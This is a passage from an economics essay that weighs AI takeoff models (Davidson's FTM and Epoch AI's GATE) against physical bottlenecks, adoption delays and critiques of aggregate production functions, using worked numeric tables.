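Potlogea and Ho take the gap as a sign that the world may be investing too little. They argue that bringing full automation forward could justify huge costs, because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If GATE is even close to right, they think current investment is too cautious and not the bubble that many people fear. But they ask readers to move only somewhat toward this view, because they can't identify the main cause of the gap and because AI may cause harm that the planner ignores.

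The reasoning is partly circular, since GATE assumes the full automation that skeptical investors doubt. But the adjustment-cost equation implies that spending $400 billion in 2025 was worthwhile even if another chip was worth only a twentieth of what the planner believes. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the spending must be a bubble, though it gives little support for spending trillions more.

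## Physical inputs the models leave out or simplify

An investor with trillions of dollars for AI still needs factories to make the chips, electricity to run them and, for manual work, robots. The FTM and GATE simplify these inputs or leave them out:

| Input | FTM | GATE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines and buildings | Unlimited AI with fixed capital raises output about sixfold | Weight of 0.35 in production (range 0.2 to 0.6) |
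| Land and natural resources | No separate input | Weight of 0 by default (range 0 to 0.3) |
| Robots | None; the model automates only cognitive tasks | None; enough computing automates manual tasks too |
| Chip factories | Preset growth in chip spending, and a delay between chip research and production | Adjustment costs with a two-year timescale |
| Electricity | Only through the price of computing | A heat limit of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year |
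| Training data | None | None |

Some of these inputs could put a ceiling on output, while others would only delay growth until someone builds more of them.

### Machines and buildings

Davidson calls the sixfold figure a "wild guess". The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold. If capital receives half of all income, the formula for the ceiling gives 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 5.7 when ρ is −0.4, so a small change in ρ, which is uncertain, could account for the difference.

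The ceiling rises as the economy builds more machines, and a richer economy can build them faster. With *GATE*'s starting figures, the world's current saving is roughly enough to replace the capital that wears out. If AI raised output sixfold with the same capital, the same saving rate would expand the capital stock, and output with it, by about 33% a year. A fourfold rise would give 20%. GATE's adjustment costs would lower these rates to 27% and 17%. Growth could therefore be very fast despite a shortage of machines, but whether it passes 30% depends on Davidson's wild guess.

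Davidson expects equipment to hold back chip research much less. He guesses that unlimited AI with fixed capital would speed up that research about 100-fold.

GATE has no such ceiling, because its elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. With a weight of 0.35 on capital and no additional machines, ten times as much labor raises output 4.5-fold, and a thousand times as much raises it 89-fold. It is hard to see how the existing factories, ships and drills could support 89 times as much output, so the FTM is more plausible here.

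### What a fixed factor does to growth

People can build more machines, but they can't build more land. GATE has an optional third factor to represent land and natural resources, with a weight of μ:

output = A × labor tasks^(0.65 − μ) × capital^0.35 × land^μ

GATE holds A, the level of general technology, constant. In a competitive economy, μ is also the share of income that goes to the owners of land and resources. Epoch AI cites no measurements for its μ range of 0 to 0.3.

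Suppose that AI has made labor accumulable, that labor and capital both start out growing at 30% a year, and that nothing wears out. Output then grows at 1 − μ times that rate. As output falls behind labor and capital, each year's investment adds a smaller percentage to them, and growth slows:

| Weight of the fixed factor | Growth at the start | After output rises 10-fold | After output rises 100-fold | In the long run |
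| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 21% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Any positive weight on land eventually stops growth, but a weight of 0.1 still allows decades of change unprecedented in living memory. The table also holds land's share of income constant. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share will rise as it becomes scarce, and growth will slow sooner.

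Better technology can offset the scarcity. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let research improve technology across the whole economy and find that growth keeps accelerating if:

research return + combined weight of accumulable inputs > 1

They use a research return of 0.32, based on data for the American economy from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, accumulable inputs need a combined weight above 0.68 to meet the condition, and all three rows of the table do. The fixed factor that ends growth in GATE only slows growth's acceleration here.

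When the condition is only narrowly met, however, growth accelerates too slowly for anyone to notice. If research progress is proportional to research input, output has to rise about 17-fold for the growth rate to double when the fixed factor has no weight, 47-fold when its weight is 0.1, and by a factor of about two quadrillion when its weight is 0.3.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think tank's reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, calls their forecast a trivial result of "knife-edge" assumptions. It expects the research return to fall toward zero without a major technological breakthrough. If the return fell to 0.05, a fixed factor with a weight of only 0.1 would stop the acceleration. Nobody has measured research returns in an economy with abundant AI researchers, so the figure of 0.32 is an extrapolation.

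### How much land and energy is left

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Even if each dollar of output kept needing as much built-up land as it does now, output could grow about 67-fold before filling that land, which would take 16 years at 30% annual growth. They also estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth.

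These figures are good evidence that land and energy won't prevent explosive growth from starting. But they include farms and forests as building land, and they measure how much land and energy exist, not how quickly anyone could put them to use.

### Electricity and chips

GATE's heat limit has the same weakness. Epoch AI assumes that computing can use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates in a year, about 100 times humanity's current energy use. The model doesn't represent power plants or grid connections, and Epoch AI lists electricity and chip manufacturing capacity among the constraints it would like to add.

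According to Asianet Newsable's report *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were already limiting data center growth. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and developers won't complete all of them.

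Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the projected increase is about 16% a year. In GATE's default run, the stock of chips grows about sixfold in the first year. More efficient chips could close only a small part of that gap. The IEA's projection is a far better guide to the next few years than a limit based on the Earth's heat, though it assumes governments' stated policies and so isn't a physical maximum.

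Electricity could also limit the last steps to full automation. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the training run of 10^32.5 physical FLOP at GATE's endpoint would take roughly 60,000 terawatt-hours on H100s, or 60 times what all data centers are projected to use in 2030. Chips at the efficiency limit Epoch AI assumes for 16-bit arithmetic would need about 300 terawatt-hours. Longer thinking time could cut either figure by a factor of about 300, but the AI would then use more electricity whenever it runs. The seriousness of the power constraint therefore depends mostly on how much chips improve and how well thinking time replaces training.

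Chip supply is also vulnerable to war. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which gives five reasons to expect later dates than the FTM's. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by about 20 months, and cites a forecasting site that put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 40%. These figures imply an average delay of eight months. But 20 months is the time other companies would need to match TSMC's technology, and replacing most of the world's supply could take much longer.

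### Robots

AI that can plan a plumbing job still needs a machine to turn the wrench. Erdil and Besiroglu have a simple growth model, without technological progress, that shows how much the machine's price could matter. In the model, output grows by more than 30% a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They estimate that the computing hardware and energy for one AI worker cost about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% is enough. They leave out robots, but note that an industrial system for a task such as spot welding cost around $100,000 in 2015. Adding one to every AI worker would raise the required saving rate to 83%. If each robot covered three human shifts, the rate would be 45%. At the world's actual saving rate of 27%, an AI worker can cost at most about $23,000, which leaves $8,000 for a robot body.

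Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production should lower prices, so these rates are too high for the economy as a whole. They still show that the case for explosive growth is much weaker for manual work than for office work.

The existing stock of robots is also small. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, up 9% from a year earlier, or one for every 770 workers in the world. Reaching one robot for every ten workers would take about 50 years at that pace, or 17 years at 30% annual growth. A commenter on Kannegieter's review expects such an expansion to create new shortages, because robot makers would suddenly need large amounts of parts that few people buy today.

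Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help the economy build physical capital of all kinds at 30% a year. They point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. This gives their estimate some support, but China was adopting existing technology and could buy machinery from richer countries, while the world as a whole would have to make all its own robots.

### Training data

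Davidson acknowledges that high-quality data, unlike computing power, isn't doubling every one to three years. He suggests that a fuller model would measure the distance to full automation in both data and computing power. Leaving data out could make his forecast too fast or too slow, depending on how quickly developers can collect or generate what they need.

Kannegieter expects problems with data to cause years of delay. AI-written text may contaminate the web, and models trained on it may get worse. Publishers may withdraw their material, professional groups may refuse to let companies train on their members' work, and courts may restrict the use of copyrighted books. Kannegieter also cites a 2022 forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026.

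So far these problems haven't stopped progress. Since early 2026, OpenAI's models have improved much faster at predicting text than in the preceding years. Lawsuits have been expensive, but training has continued. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, while two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use. The worry is more convincing for skills people rarely write down, and for robots, which need data from the physical world.

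### Will something always get in the way?

Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop in the FTM and argues only that it will run more slowly. Besides the points about data and Taiwan, Kannegieter also argues that AI lacks common sense and that Davidson overestimates how much automation will add to output and how much adding researchers will speed up progress.

The argument about common sense has weakened since it was made. Kannegieter cited a set of visual puzzles on which the best program scored 31% and people averaged 84%, but OpenAI's o3 scored above 75% about a year later.

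Kannegieter uses the example of a bank trader to show why output might be lower than expected. The trader brings in $150,000 a year and costs the bank $100,000. A program that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary is more profitable, so the bank replaces the trader even though its output falls by $10,000. This is a fair objection to Davidson's assumption that AI at least matches human output on the tasks it takes over. However, total output falls only if the trader produces less than $10,000 a year in their next job.

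Kannegieter lowers the FTM's exponent on research effort from 0.7 to 0.1, which moves the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. One might expect such a large change to delay it by more than five years.

The broader argument is that removing one bottleneck exposes another, so growth never becomes explosive. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that people are the final consumers and have only 24 hours a day to consume. If the owners of capital used all their income to build more capital, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if people insisted on human workers for a quarter of what they buy, and σ were only a third, output could still rise eightfold. Growth would be explosive if that increase took less than eight years. Statistics agencies also count new chips and robots as output whether or not anyone consumes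 what the machines produce, although investors would stop buying the machines if they expected no customers.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many arguments against explosive growth don't include an estimate of how much growth a bottleneck would allow. Some resource must eventually run out, but that matters for the forecast only if it happens before growth reaches 30%. By this standard, a critic who expects bottlenecks has to name the scarce input and estimate how much of it each unit of output needs and how fast its supply can grow.

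The demand for specifics can go too far, because nobody can list every obstacle in advance. Erdil and Besiroglu try to allow for this with a rough calculation from history. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since agriculture began, and one new bottleneck, slower population growth, has appeared in that time. From this they get a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold, though a single past bottleneck is very little evidence for any percentage. They then lower the estimate and judge it "unlikely" that scarce land, energy or capital will block explosive growth.

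They examine nine objections, including regulation and slow automation, and rate each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Yet they consider explosive growth this century only about as likely as not, even if AI can do nearly all tasks. These judgments are compatible, because if five independent objections each had a 13% chance of succeeding, there would be a 50% chance that at least one did. The objections aren't independent, though, since very capable AI would help people get around all of them, which makes it less likely that at least one will succeed.

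Critics could also make any model produce ordinary growth. A GATE user could raise the weight of land and make tasks harder to substitute until output grew by 3% a year. The result would show what assumptions normal growth requires, but would give no reason to believe them. Leaving an input out is also an assumption, because GATE's default settings in effect give land and natural resources no weight.

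Economists can use prices to test a proposed bottleneck without assuming the growth rate it is supposed to explain. If an input limits output, buyers should bid up its price, and its share of income should rise until someone finds more of it or a substitute. The current shortages of memory and grid connections are constraints in this sense, but companies can relieve them by building more. A bottleneck could keep growth near 3% for decades only if it persisted even when its high price gave everyone, including the AI, a strong reason to remove it.

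## Delays between what AI can do and what the economy uses

Businesses can take years to use an AI system that already does a job well and cheaply. The FTM and GATE both leave out this delay.

The FTM counts a task as one AI could "readily" automate if organizations could make the switch within a year, regardless of when they start. If hospitals could hand their scheduling to AI in eight months but won't consider it until 2035, the FTM treats the task as automated now and adds the gain to output. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 2.4 years two years before full automation. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model has no deployment lags.

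GATE's planner uses AI for a task once the benefits exceed the costs. Adjustment costs make it expensive to buy chips and machines quickly, but nothing in the model slows companies' use of them. *GATE* lists bottlenecks to add later, including rules that protect occupations such as lawyer and judge. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that the model misses the most important questions about a future with no AI takeoff because it leaves out regulatory, legal and social frictions.

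Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes between how fast AI's abilities grow and how fast its effects on the world grow. He considers the effects more important but harder to forecast, so his main results are about abilities.

### What holds up adoption

Electricity is the standard historical example of such a delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), citing the economic historian Paul David, notes that it took decades to raise measured productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't reach half until around 1920. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that turned long shafts, and they gained little by replacing it with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine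 its own motor and rearranged the floor, which often required a new building. Similarly, companies bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995.

Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a company takes 10 of its 100 employees off their normal work for two years to redesign the business around AI. Sales fall by 10%, and so does measured productivity, because statisticians don't count the new way of working as something the company produced. If sales then rise to 20% above their old level, measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. They estimated that, after correcting for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher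 than official figures showed. Weak productivity growth in the first years of AI adoption is therefore poor evidence that AI is useless. But the redesign does take people away from other work, and GATE doesn't include the output lost as a result.

GATE allows only two cases for workers displaced by AI. Either they all move to other tasks immediately, or none of them ever works again. Anything in between would make the planner's problem much harder, because the best task for a displaced worker depends on which tasks AI will take over next. *GATE* cites research on large economic shocks, which typically finds substantial barriers to workers moving between industries, occupations and regions.

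In one possible intermediate case, AI takes over 10% of the remaining human jobs each year and each displaced worker needs two years to retrain. About one worker in six is then between jobs at any time, and output is at most a sixth lower than if everyone moved immediately. With five years of retraining, one worker in three is between jobs. In both cases, output grows at the same rate as before once the share of people retraining stabilizes. Slow retraining therefore greatly reduces output without stopping growth, whereas GATE's conservative setting permanently removes displaced workers.

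Liability and licensing can delay the use of AI even where it performs well. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models rapid AI adoption, treats adoption separately from capability because companies also have to check the AI's work, connect it to their systems and answer for its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and physician training. By contrast, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Small and medium-sized companies, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to adopt AI quickly.

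Governments could also restrict AI because the public demands it, and organized opposition could slow its spread even where it is legal. Some of these barriers would only delay adoption, but a permanent rule that only a human judge may sentence a defendant would create a weak link that caps output.

### How much businesses and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from less than a fifth to more than three quarters, depending on the question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from late 2025. Companies told the Census Bureau whether they used AI in any business function, workers in a second survey answered questions about generative AI, and executives in a third answered questions about their companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, adds an estimate that weights each company by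 its number of employees.

| What the survey measured | Period | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies using AI | End of 2025 | 18% |
| Companies using AI, weighted by employees (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Companies using AI, weighted by employees (executive survey) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers using it at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |

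Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to large companies, which use AI more and employ most people. But weighting the Census Bureau's data by employees raises its figure from 18% to only 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the difference must come from who answered and how they understood the question. Executives may count small experiments as AI use, or feel pressure to report using it.

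Growth in AI use is easier to measure because the Census Bureau asked companies the same, narrower question for two years. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. If use continued along a typical S-curve at that pace, going from 10% to 90% of companies would take about nine years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share measured by the broader question stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% of companies expected to use AI within six months.

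A company that uses AI may still use it for very little of its work. In the executive survey, 35% of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey of workers, estimated from its November 2024 round that users of generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. These savings are based on workers' own estimates, and saved time doesn't always become extra output.

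Researchers find larger effects when they study a single task. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found that it raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. In Denmark, Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official employment records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the researchers found no effect on pay or hours in the records and ruled out average effects of more than 2%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports the same contrast across the research and gives slow adjustment by organizations and labor markets as the likely reason.

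That explanation is plausible, but early AI may also have been less useful for whole jobs than for the tasks researchers chose to study. The data can't separate slow adoption from limited ability, and they predate the more capable systems of late 2026.

### A three-year takeoff with slow adoption

Suppose AI's abilities grow from 20% to 100% of tasks over three years. Businesses adopt it along an S-curve that reaches 10% of the tasks AI can do in year 5, half in year 10 and 90% in year 15. This is close to the pace in the Census data, although those data count companies, not tasks. The deployed share is the share of tasks AI can do multiplied by the share of those that businesses have handed over:

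| Year | Tasks AI can do | Share of those adopted | Deployed share of all tasks | Growth from automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1.2% | 0.2% | |
| 1 | 47% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 73% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 21% | 21% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 29% | 29% | 12% |
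| 9 | 100% | 39% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 11 | 100% | 61% | 61% | 28% |
| 12 | 100% | 71% | 71% | 34% |

The last column is the percentage by which automation raises output over the previous year if AI only keeps pace with people and displaced workers move to other tasks. If businesses adopted AI immediately, output would grow by 50% in the first year. With the S-curve, growth doesn't pass 30% until year 12. In year 3, AI becomes able to do everything but does only 4% of the work.

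Delay also changes the order of events. AI takes over a fifth of all tasks in year 7, four years after it becomes able to do them all. People now earn about $10 trillion a year for doing that fifth. Davidson similarly thinks AI that could overpower humanity may arrive before AI adds $10 trillion a year to the economy, so economic statistics could be a late warning.

In this example, growth becomes explosive only if the adoption curve is steep enough, and the curve's midpoint determines when that happens. If adoption took 20 years instead of ten to rise from 10% to 90%, growth from automation would never pass 25% a year. For growth to exceed 30%, that rise has to take less than about 17 years. Growth could be faster if AI did far more of each task than people used to.

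The shape of the curve matters most in the early years. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests a different rule for countries that import AI, under which they close a constant fraction of the gap with the frontier each year. If businesses closed half of the gap every ten years, they would have deployed AI on about 12% of tasks by year 3, compared with 4% on the S-curve.

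### When delay slows AI itself

The example assumes that AI's abilities follow a fixed three-year path. This is reasonable if AI developers use their own systems right away while everyone else waits. Delay then postpones growth in the wider economy without slowing AI progress much. But if AI research is also slow to adopt AI, or if low revenue cuts investment, the path will take longer than three years.

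In the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff lasts 5 years with Davidson's best-guess settings and 14 years when he removes all the acceleration that comes from AI doing research and other work. Long enough delays in putting AI to use could therefore nearly triple takeoff time.

Davidson expects a much smaller effect. He thinks takeoff will take about 30% longer than the model predicts, or 6.5 years instead of 5. The 30% covers delays in using AI for AI research, the time workers need to move to other tasks, and work in developing AI that the model omits, such as gathering data. It doesn't cover an unusual effort to slow down because of catastrophic risks. Davidson made the adjustment by eye. His median rises only from 2.9 years in the Monte Carlo analysis to 3, because he also raised the probability of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The slower scenarios change more, with the 80th percentile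 rising from 7.6 to 10 years and the 90th from 12.5 to 20.

The delay's effect on investment depends on how far ahead investors look. In the FTM, investors start raising AI spending rapidly once AI *could* automate 6% of tasks. In the example, that has already happened by year 0. If they waited until AI was actually doing 6% of tasks, they would start between years 3 and 4, after AI had become able to do every task. The rapid growth in real-world AI spending suggests investors don't wait that long.

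Even investors with perfect foresight would spend less if adoption were slow. At GATE's discount rate, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of a benefit by about 40%. It reduces the value of chips more, because in GATE they lose 30% of their capacity a year, which leaves about 5% after ten years. An investor who expected little demand for a decade would wait to buy most of the chips, which could explain much of the gap between the planner's $25 trillion and actual spending. Waiting probably can't explain the whole gap, because adoption is gradual and a trained model in GATE never goes out of date.

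An outside reviewer of the FTM argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that growth can't approach infinity unless the delay between inventing a technology and using it shrinks toward zero. Because jobs are hard to automate partially, Davidson assumes a smaller effective FLOP gap, which accounts for some delay. The reviewer doubts that this assumption can always stand in for delay, because a smaller gap shortens takeoff but still allows runaway growth.

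The reviewer is right about the mathematics, but a short delay may make little practical difference. If software efficiency takes a month to double at first, and each later doubling takes about 5% less time, a doubling still takes about two weeks when software reaches GATE's ceiling. A delay of a day or two would barely affect this path, but a delay of several months would prevent it.

### Would better AI spread faster?

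Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production because neither deals directly with the public, so developers face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers. Coding assistants have spread quickly, which supports this expectation for software. In Allen's data, professional services, which include computer and engineering companies, also had one of the highest rates of AI use, at about 33% of companies.

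The argument is weaker for chips, because a better design still has to be manufactured, which may first require new equipment. The FTM includes part of this delay, but AI could still be slow to improve the factories, where a mistake can ruin expensive production.

More capable AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. A company would need much less redesign to use an AI that could learn a job from colleagues, as a new employee does. Automating one task can also make the next easier to automate, because the company has already standardized the work. Davidson thinks including this effect in the FTM would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A very fast takeoff would require automating many tasks without help from earlier automation. During a slow one, that help would have time to build up and speed up later automation.

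Rapid progress can also give a company a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models AI adoption as an investment that a company can't easily reverse. Suppose a system built around today's AI costs $100,000 and would save $30,000 a year, but the company expects to rebuild it next year for a much better model. If the company waits, it gives up $30,000 in savings but avoids paying the $100,000 twice. If it can swap the new model into the existing system, it no longer has this reason to wait. The paper therefore gives no general rule for whether faster progress speeds up or slows down adoption.

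The evidence on these delays is mixed so far. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three. But most of them needed only a browser and didn't have to reorganize a company. In Allen's data, the share of companies using AI grew more slowly in the spring of 2025, while use at work grew fastest in the last quarter of the year. Delays in medicine are harder to shorten with better AI, because the systems delayed by three to five years already match human doctors in tests.

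## Whether one production function can describe the economy

The FTM and GATE both calculate world output with an equation whose form never changes, however quickly businesses adopt AI. Its inputs are total capital, total labor and the amount done of each task on a fixed list. GATE uses the same weight on capital and the same value of ρ for 2025 as for an economy where AI does everything. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether such an equation can describe even an ordinary economy.

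### Adding up capital

A country's capital includes ovens, office blocks and oil tankers. These share no physical unit, so statisticians add up their values. In 1953 Joan Robinson, an economist in Cambridge, England, objected that the "quantity of capital" in a production function had no clear unit. Economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, defended the concept, and the dispute became known as the Cambridge capital controversy.

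*The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) retells the example with which Samuelson conceded the point in 1966. Producers can make a product in two ways. Method A takes 7 units of labor one period before the product is finished. Method B takes 2 units two periods before and 6 when it is finished. Producers pay interest on early wages, so if R is one plus the interest rate per period, A costs 7R and B costs 2R² + 6. A is cheaper at interest rates below 50%, B between 50% and 100%, and A again above 100%. If a period lasts ten years, the cheaper method changes at about 4% and 7% a year.

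In the textbook production function, a lower interest rate always leads producers to use more capital per worker. That can't be true here, whichever method one calls more capital-intensive. The problem is more worrying in a fast transition, because interest rates should rise sharply when people expect rapid growth. Higher rates would change the value of every long-lived asset, so the measured capital stock could change a lot even if nobody added or scrapped a machine.

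Franklin Fisher worked out when the capital of different firms can be treated as one total. Even if the firms make the same product, their production functions must be identical except for differences in how efficient their capital is. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, report Fisher's later conclusion that adding up labor and output raises similar problems, and that calling the aggregate production function an approximation doesn't solve them. A good approximation requires an economy that nearly meets the conditions, and real economies don't. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, call the problems "insurmountable".

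Baqaee and Farhi reach the same conclusion for almost any group of inputs. They also find that an aggregate can match the effect of a small change in each input, because that effect equals the input's share of income. But it generally gets wrong how the effect changes as the input grows. The error may be tiny in a forecast of next year's output, but a forecast of explosive growth depends on how the effect changes over a large increase in the input.

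An aggregate function can also fit well for reasons unrelated to any firm's technology. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker imagined production units that each need fixed amounts of two inputs, so no unit can replace one input with the other. The amounts vary across units according to a particular statistical distribution. When wages rise, the units that need a lot of labor become unprofitable and close. As a result, the economy as a whole behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, although the elasticity inside every unit is 0.

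GATE's Cobb-Douglas function could therefore be right even if no factory can swap workers for machines. But in Houthakker's economy the elasticity depends on which production units exist, and AI would replace or redesign many of them.

### A restaurant and a frozen-meal factory

Baqaee and Farhi derive a formula for how the elasticity between capital and labor depends on individual businesses. For businesses that find it equally easy to replace workers with machines, it is:

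aggregate elasticity = (1 − v) × elasticity within businesses + v × elasticity between products

The weight v is larger when the businesses differ more in how much of their costs goes to capital. (It is the variance of their capital shares, divided by k(1 − k), where k is the average share.)

Suppose an economy consists of a restaurant and a frozen-meal factory whose sales, for simplicity, are always equal. Capital accounts for 20% of the restaurant's costs and 80% of the factory's. Within each business, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5. Customers switch between the two kinds of meal fairly readily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. The factory then automates completely, and later the restaurant installs a robot kitchen.

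| Stage | Restaurant's capital share | Factory's capital share | v | Aggregate elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 20% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Factory fully automated | 20% | 100% | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Robot kitchen installed | 80% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The aggregate elasticity rises above 1 and then falls well below its starting value, even though customers' willingness to switch and the elasticity within each business stay the same. An economist who measured 0.86 at the start and assumed it stayed constant would miss both changes. They matter because a shortage of workers caps output only while the elasticity is below 1.

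A constant elasticity is a safe assumption in one special case, when the elasticity within businesses equals the elasticity between products. The aggregate elasticity then has that same value no matter which businesses automate.

In American data, the corrections from modeling industries separately have been modest. Baqaee and Farhi compared a single production function for the whole economy with a model of separate industries that supply one another. In the industry model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and less skilled workers fell from 1.05 to 0.93, and the one between capital and skilled workers barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.66. As a result, the share of the rise in skilled workers' relative pay that cheaper equipment could explain fell by a fifth. Automating most work would change capital shares far more, so these small corrections don't show that a single function would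 remain accurate.

### What a good fit proves

Production functions often fit economic data extremely well, which is one reason economists kept using them. Felipe and McCombie argue that the fit comes from bookkeeping. In the national accounts, all output is paid out as either wages or profits:

output = wage × labor + profit rate × capital

If labor's share of income stays constant at *a*, algebra turns this into:

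output = constant × wage^a × (profit rate)^(1−a) × labor^a × capital^(1−a)

Value added equals wages plus profits by definition. When the income shares of labor and capital are steady, this identity can be rewritten as a Cobb-Douglas function, with wage and profit rates in place of the technology term. The data will then fit the function regardless of how firms produce. When the shares change, a CES function can fit for the same reason.

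In 1974, Anwar Shaikh fitted a production function to invented data whose points spelled the word HUMBUG on a graph. Using the method of Solow's 1957 study of American growth, he got a nearly perfect fit, with a correlation of 0.996. Solow replied that the fit disappeared if technology was assumed to improve along a steady trend. Felipe and McCombie ran that test on Solow's own American data, and the estimated effect of capital was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

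Solow later argued that Shaikh's reasoning proved too much, since it would apply equally to a single firm with well-defined physical inputs. Felipe and McCombie answer that an economist with physical data wouldn't need prices, and without prices there is no accounting identity to produce the fit.

Felipe and McCombie simulated ten firms to show how a production function estimated from dollar values can differ from the physical one. In physical terms, the exponent on labor is 0.25 and the exponent on capital is 0.75. Each firm sets its price by adding a third to its labor costs. When Felipe and McCombie estimated the function from dollar values, they got 0.75 for labor and 0.25 for capital. They got the same exponents when they replaced the physical quantities with random numbers. If AI made labor ten times as abundant in this economy, the estimated function would predict a 5.6-fold rise in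 output, but the true rise would be 1.8-fold.

Felipe and McCombie conclude that the aggregate production function is close to meaningless, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a good fit doesn't show whether one exists. Output equals wages plus profits by accounting identity, so the function can fit the data well either way. Capital's steady share of about a third of American income is therefore weak support for GATE's weight of 0.35. The criticism applies less to estimates like Humlum's, which are based on how companies change their staffing when wages change.

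### From small changes to very large ones

Researchers estimate elasticities in economies that usually change by a few percent a year. Over that range, very different production functions give almost the same output. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, with capital fixed and labor initially receiving 65% of income.

| Increase in labor | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.6 | Elasticity of 0.3 |
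| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.064 | 1.063 | 1.061 |
| 10-fold | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 89 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

Economists can use income data to distinguish production functions with different elasticities of substitution. After a 10% increase in labor, labor's share of income would stay at 65% if the elasticity were 1 but fall to about 60% if it were 0.3. Economists can estimate the elasticity near today's economy this way, but they would be guessing if they assumed it stayed the same after a thousandfold increase.

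Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect it to change, even if σ, the elasticity between tasks, never does. They show that their economy of many tasks can be written as a function of total capital and total labor:

output = [(B × capital)^((σ−1)/σ) + (A × labor)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A and B depend on which tasks machines do. If that set of tasks were fixed, σ would also be the elasticity between capital and labor. But companies automate more when wages rise, which changes A and B, so the measured elasticity is higher than σ.

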